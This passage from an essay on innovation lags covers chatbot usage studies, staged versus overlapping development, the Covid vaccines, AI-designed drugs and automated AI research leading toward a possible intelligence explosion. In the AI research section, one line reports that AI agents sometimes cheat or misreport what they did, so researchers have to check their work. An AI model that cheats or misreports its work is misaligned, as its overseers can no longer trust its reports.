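The ten months for GPT-3 are an upper limit, since the models kept improving during 2022. But starting the count in 2020 may leave out some earlier waiting. In the interview quoted in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman says he thinks that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019. That would add one or two years, but the delay would come as much from not knowing how to build the product as from not knowing what it was for.

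### What people do with chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of chatbot use, covers 1.5 million conversations. It found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of them. Work messages grew, but messages unrelated to work grew faster, rising from 53 percent of the total to more than 70 percent. Programming, one of the most profitable uses of AI, accounted for only 4.2 percent of messages, according to National Review.

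What people do with ChatGPT has changed as they have gained experience. Requests for information rose from 14 to 24 percent of messages while writing fell from 36 percent, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* uses different categories. It classifies 49 percent of messages as requests for information or advice, 40 percent as requests to do a task, and 11 percent as neither, usually personal reflection or play.

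*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), a study from outside the company, found uses that are lost in these broad categories. It covers the complete histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, or 202,590 conversations. Pakistanis often translated between Urdu and English, Nigerians asked about current affairs, and Brazilians reflected on their own lives. In all four countries, self-expression grew from a very small share of conversations to about 20 percent or more. The share of conversations in which users handed over a task did not grow in three years. The participants were mostly young people who do small paid jobs online, so they do not represent their countries. But self-expression also rose within individual users, so newcomers with different habits cannot fully explain the increase.

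A company probably wouldn't have set out in 2020 to build one product for translating Urdu, discussing religion and talking over a bad day. People found these uses without waiting for a product designed for each.

People also try more things the longer they use a tool. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so it can never fall.

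Learning to use the tool well also takes time. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was still about three points among people doing the same narrow task. Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it before the study, so practice may explain only part of the difference.

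### Whether users can find the best uses themselves

A tool that takes requests in plain language removes much of the cost of a trial. North American had to lease out machines to learn that offices did not want them. A chatbot user who wonders whether it can plan a week's meals finds out in a minute. If a useful idea occurs to one person in a million, and ten million people each have an independent chance of thinking of it, the chance that at least one does is

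*1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000*

or more than 99.99 percent.

People's ideas are not independent, however. People tend to try AI on what they already do with search engines, tutors and editors, much as Bell patented the telephone as a better telegraph. In Anthropic's February 2026 sample, the ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of conversations, down from 24 percent three months earlier, so use was becoming more varied. But almost all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples, so known uses were spreading faster than new ones were appearing. People who find a valuable use may also keep it to themselves, or not realize that others would want it.

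New abilities create uses that nobody could have tried before. After OpenAI released a better image tool in April 2026, requests involving images and other media rose to 7.8 percent of messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). So the search for uses starts again, at least in part, with each major improvement. Each new search should be shorter than the first, since users already have the product and know how to ask.

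Finding a use is harder when the result of a trial takes a long time to judge, even if the trial itself is cheap. Rosenberg gives examples from medicine. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before researchers established that it reduces heart attacks. Beta blockers were first used for two heart conditions, and doctors now prescribe them for more than twenty conditions, mostly because of discoveries made after the drugs were on sale. After new scanners arrived, researchers often needed years to learn which features of the images were signs of disease.

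Some of the most valuable uses of AI are probably slow to test. A programmer knows within minutes whether a piece of code runs, which may be one reason coding became a large business so early. A school that wants to know whether an AI tutor helps students has to wait for exam results, and may then want to change the tutor and try again. If each round takes a school year and the school needs three rounds, finding out how best to use the tutor will take three years. More schools could test different versions at the same time, but none of them could finish a round sooner.

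## What happens to the total lag when stages shrink or overlap

AI can greatly shorten some stages of an innovation lag and leave others almost unchanged. If the stages run one after another, the slow stages soon make up most of the remaining time. If they overlap, speeding up a stage that wasn't delaying commercial use doesn't shorten the total lag.

### Stages that follow one another

Suppose a lag has *n* stages, and stage *i* takes *dᵢ* years but becomes *sᵢ* times as fast. If each stage starts only when the previous one ends, the new lag is

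*L = d₁/s₁ + d₂/s₂ + … + dₙ/sₙ*

The products that Agarwal and Bayus studied in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* took a mean of 30 years from invention to commercial introduction, by the highest figure that later papers quote, and another 14 years to takeoff. If only the years before the first sale go ten times as fast, the total falls from 44 years to 17:

| What speeds up | Invention to first sale | First sale to takeoff | Total years |
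|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 14 | 44 |
| Before the first sale, tenfold | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Before the first sale, to no time at all | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| After the first sale, tenfold | 30 | 1.4 | 31.4 |
| Everything, tenfold | 3 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

If the stages that make up two-thirds of the lag run ten times as fast, the whole process runs only 2.6 times as fast. Speeding those stages up further can save at most another three years.

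This illustration assumes that all 30 years were work that can be sped up. Some of that time was probably spent waiting, as with synthetic rubber. If 20 of the 30 years were waiting, making the work ten times as fast would still leave a total lag of 35 years.

It also assumes that the 14 years after the first sale stay the same, which may be too pessimistic. Agarwal and Bayus attribute takeoff largely to better products, so part of that time is spent on engineering. If engineering takes up half of the 14 years and also becomes ten times as fast, the total drops to about 11 years.

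The starting figures may not suit software in any case, since they come from physical products that succeeded.

### Stages that overlap

Suppose a company needs six months to design a device, twelve to test it, nine to build a factory and one to launch. Done in sequence, this takes 28 months. If the company builds the factory during the tests, it takes

*6 + max(12, 9) + 1 = 19 months*

The critical path now runs through design, testing and launch, so a software company that needs no factory would also take 19 months. In the sequential version, skipping the factory would have saved nine months.

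Halving the tests to six months saves only three months, because the launch then has to wait for the factory. A company that halves the tests and also needs no factory saves six months and finishes in 13. Two improvements together can therefore save more time than the sum of what each would save alone. AI products that are software and skip the factory get the full benefit of any later reduction in testing.

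Overlapping stages costs money when one of them fails. If a factory costs $200 million and the device has a 60 percent chance of passing its tests, building the factory before the tests finish wastes an average of $80 million. In return, the company gains nine months of sales, which for most products are probably worth less than that.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

Getting a Covid-19 vaccine nine months sooner was worth far more than the cost of a factory. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days later. The FDA authorized Moderna's vaccine for emergency use on December 18, 340 days after the company chose the design, and had authorized Pfizer and BioNTech's a week earlier. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

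Researchers had done much of the work in advance. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a protein from the virus. Scientists had injected mRNA into mice in 1990, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported a way to keep it from provoking a harmful immune reaction. Others had developed tiny fat droplets to carry it into cells. Work on MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, had shown how to hold the protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. The 340-day figure excludes all of this work, and the lag is about thirty years if counted from the mouse experiments.

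Moderna then overlapped steps that companies usually take one at a time:

| Work | Dates in 2020 | What Moderna did not wait for |
|---|---|---|
| First human trial | From March 16 | Full results from animal tests |
| Second trial | From late May | The end of the first trial |
| Final trial, about 30,000 people | From July 27 | The end of the second trial |
| Production in volume | From the summer | Proof that the vaccine worked |
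| FDA review | November 30 to December 18 | Long-term results, which the company kept collecting |

The US government took on much of the financial risk through Operation Warp Speed, which committed more than $10 billion in 2020 and backed several vaccines at once because some were likely to fail. Merck abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021. Sanofi and GSK had to reformulate theirs after it produced a weak immune response in older people. A Baltimore factory contaminated millions of doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, making them unusable.

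Money could not shorten the biological waits in Moderna's Covid vaccine trial. Participants got their two doses four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the last dose. Moderna also had to wait for enough participants to catch Covid. Its main analysis counted 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group. Infections were rising fast in the United States that fall, so the trial took less time than it would have in a quieter year.

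The final trial and the review took 144 of the 340 days. Designing the vaccine took two, so an AI system that did it instantly would have barely shortened the total.

After authorization, production and delivery determined how long people waited. About 2.8 million Americans had received a first dose by December 30, against a government year-end target of 20 million. Without early production, the wait would have been much longer.

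### More hypotheses than experiments

Scientists who use AI already report a bottleneck of this kind. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

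Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses and makes testing 10 percent faster, the laboratory thinks of 20 a month and tests 8.8. It gets only 10 percent more results, and its backlog grows by 11.2 a month.

A growing backlog can still help if the scientists, or the AI, can tell which ideas are most promising, because a laboratory with twenty ideas can then test those. Codreanu and colleagues also found a tendency toward safer questions, which suggests that some of the extra ideas are not very ambitious.

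The imbalance arises because AI helps most with work on a computer. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that the same survey showed much less help in the laboratory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the answer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

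How much faster could research go if scientists used today's AI fully? Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) looks at this using 207,000 research sessions. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, AI could take over 27 to 52 percent of the researcher hours in a new project, depending on the field, with a median of 38 percent. If a share *f* of the hours disappears and the rest stay the same, research speeds up by a factor of

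*1 / (1 − f)*

That gives 1.6 for the median field and 2.1 for the highest. The study's own estimates are 2.02 for statistics and 1.96 for computer science, both close to the higher figure. Automating every research task would raise output 16-fold. These figures are scenarios rather than measurements, and they come from a company that sells the AI.

In drug development, AI can speed up design a lot but shorten the total wait for patients only a little. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Going from target to molecule took about 18 months, compared with about four and a half years by a common industry estimate. Human trials began about a year later, in early 2022. In an early trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 milliliters of lung capacity over 12 weeks, according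 to Insilico Medicine (2026). The first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval, received the drug in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years later if all goes well.

| Step | With ordinary design, in years | Rentosertib, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Target to molecule | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 | 1 |
| Human trials and approval | About 8 | About 8, if approval comes around 2030 |
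| Total | About 13.5 | About 10.5 |

Design was three times as fast, but the total time fell by only about 22 percent. If AI had designed the molecule in a day, approval would come a year and a half sooner. Part of the eight years is not spent on testing. Insilico announced the results of the early trial in late 2024 but did not treat the first Phase 3 patient until almost two years later, presumably because it was planning, talking with regulators and raising money. Some of that time could be cut.

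AI might help more by raising the success rate of drugs in human trials. About 8 percent now win approval, so companies test about twelve drugs in people for each one approved. If AI doubled that rate, they would need to test about six. Patients would get more new drugs each year, though each drug would still take as long to test.

### AI agents in AI research

AI research has few physical steps, so AI agents can do more of it than of drug development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from AI companies. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

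If that 26 percent now takes no time and everything else takes as long as before, the work goes 1.35 times as fast, near the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic. The calculation probably understates the gain, since agents also help with the other 74 percent.

Three things still hold the work up:

- People: agents sometimes cheat or misreport what they did, so researchers have to check them. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.
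- Computing power: researchers test ideas by training models, and agents that propose more ideas do not bring more chips with them.
- Training time: a large training run can take three months or more, however many agents are waiting for the result.

AI could make research labor very plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. That would equal the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from two million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI reaches expert level at today's running costs and that OpenAI uses all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers.

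The main dispute is whether so many researchers would be useful without more computing power. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four AI companies to estimate how easily labor can replace computing power. If small experiments are enough to test an idea, labor replaces it quite well. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, labor hardly replaces it at all, and extra researchers mostly wait for computing power. Chan and colleagues say nobody has the data to settle which is true.

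Their calculation of how fast progress could become leaves out limits on computing power and data. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, including how efficiently it runs. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers, and *A* grows at the rate

*g = c × A^(λ − β)*

where *c* is a constant, *λ* is how much progress extra researchers bring, and *β* is how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Progress accelerates if the ratio *r = λ/β* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Estimates for three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, each doubling of *A* takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would take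 about five weeks.

The estimates of *r* are weak, and the 90 percent range extends below 1 for two of the three areas. If *λ* were 0.8, each doubling would take about 16 percent longer than the last.

The result also conflicts with the length of training runs. At ten times today's pace, a three-month run would span as much progress as two and a half years does now, so a model would be badly out of date by the time its training ended. Runs would have to become much shorter for progress to get that fast. Developers could improve one model repeatedly after its main training, as they do with reinforcement learning, or train more efficiently. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

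### Whether the remaining stages cap the gain

The argument for a cap follows from the formula 1/(1 − *f*), which gives the highest possible speed-up when AI removes a share *f* of the time:

| Share of the time that AI removes | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times |

Most technologies outside software have stages that AI cannot yet remove. A new gas turbine takes five years to arrive, and a drug trial has to follow patients for months. Chan and colleagues take the possibility of very fast AI progress seriously, but they accept that even AI far better than people at most tasks might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

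The table also supports an argument on the other side, because going from 90 to 99 percent matters far more than going from zero to 50. Small early gains are therefore poor evidence about what happens when AI can do nearly everything. Chan and colleagues cite a growth model by Tom Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research quickly enough produces explosive growth, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks those will be or how much they would slow progress.

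Firms can also replace a slow stage instead of speeding it up. Determining a protein's shape in the laboratory could take months or years, but AlphaFold 2, an AI model from Google DeepMind, can usually predict it in minutes or hours, so for many purposes researchers no longer need the experiment. Gamble (2026) points out in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that prediction and validation remain different steps, and a predicted protein shape does not show whether a drug is safe. Replacing a stage therefore works only where a prediction is accurate enough to act on without a test.

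Cheap AI labor also makes overlapping stages more attractive. A company that can redesign a product in a day risks less by preparing the factory or sales campaign before the design is final. Agents could prepare a firm's data and old systems while developers are still improving the model.

The argument for a cap on the speed-up seems stronger for drugs and machines, where the slow stages depend on bodies, materials and construction. The cap seems easier to get around in AI research, where the slow stages are mostly computations that developers can redesign. But a tenfold speed-up of AI research is a guess about what happens after full automation, and the measured gain so far is at most about threefold.

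Some ways of bypassing a slow stage need permission. In 2020 several scientists proposed giving volunteers a Covid-19 vaccine and then deliberately infecting them, to avoid waiting for natural infections. Researchers in Britain began infecting volunteers only in March 2021, after the first vaccines were already in use, and those volunteers were unvaccinated.
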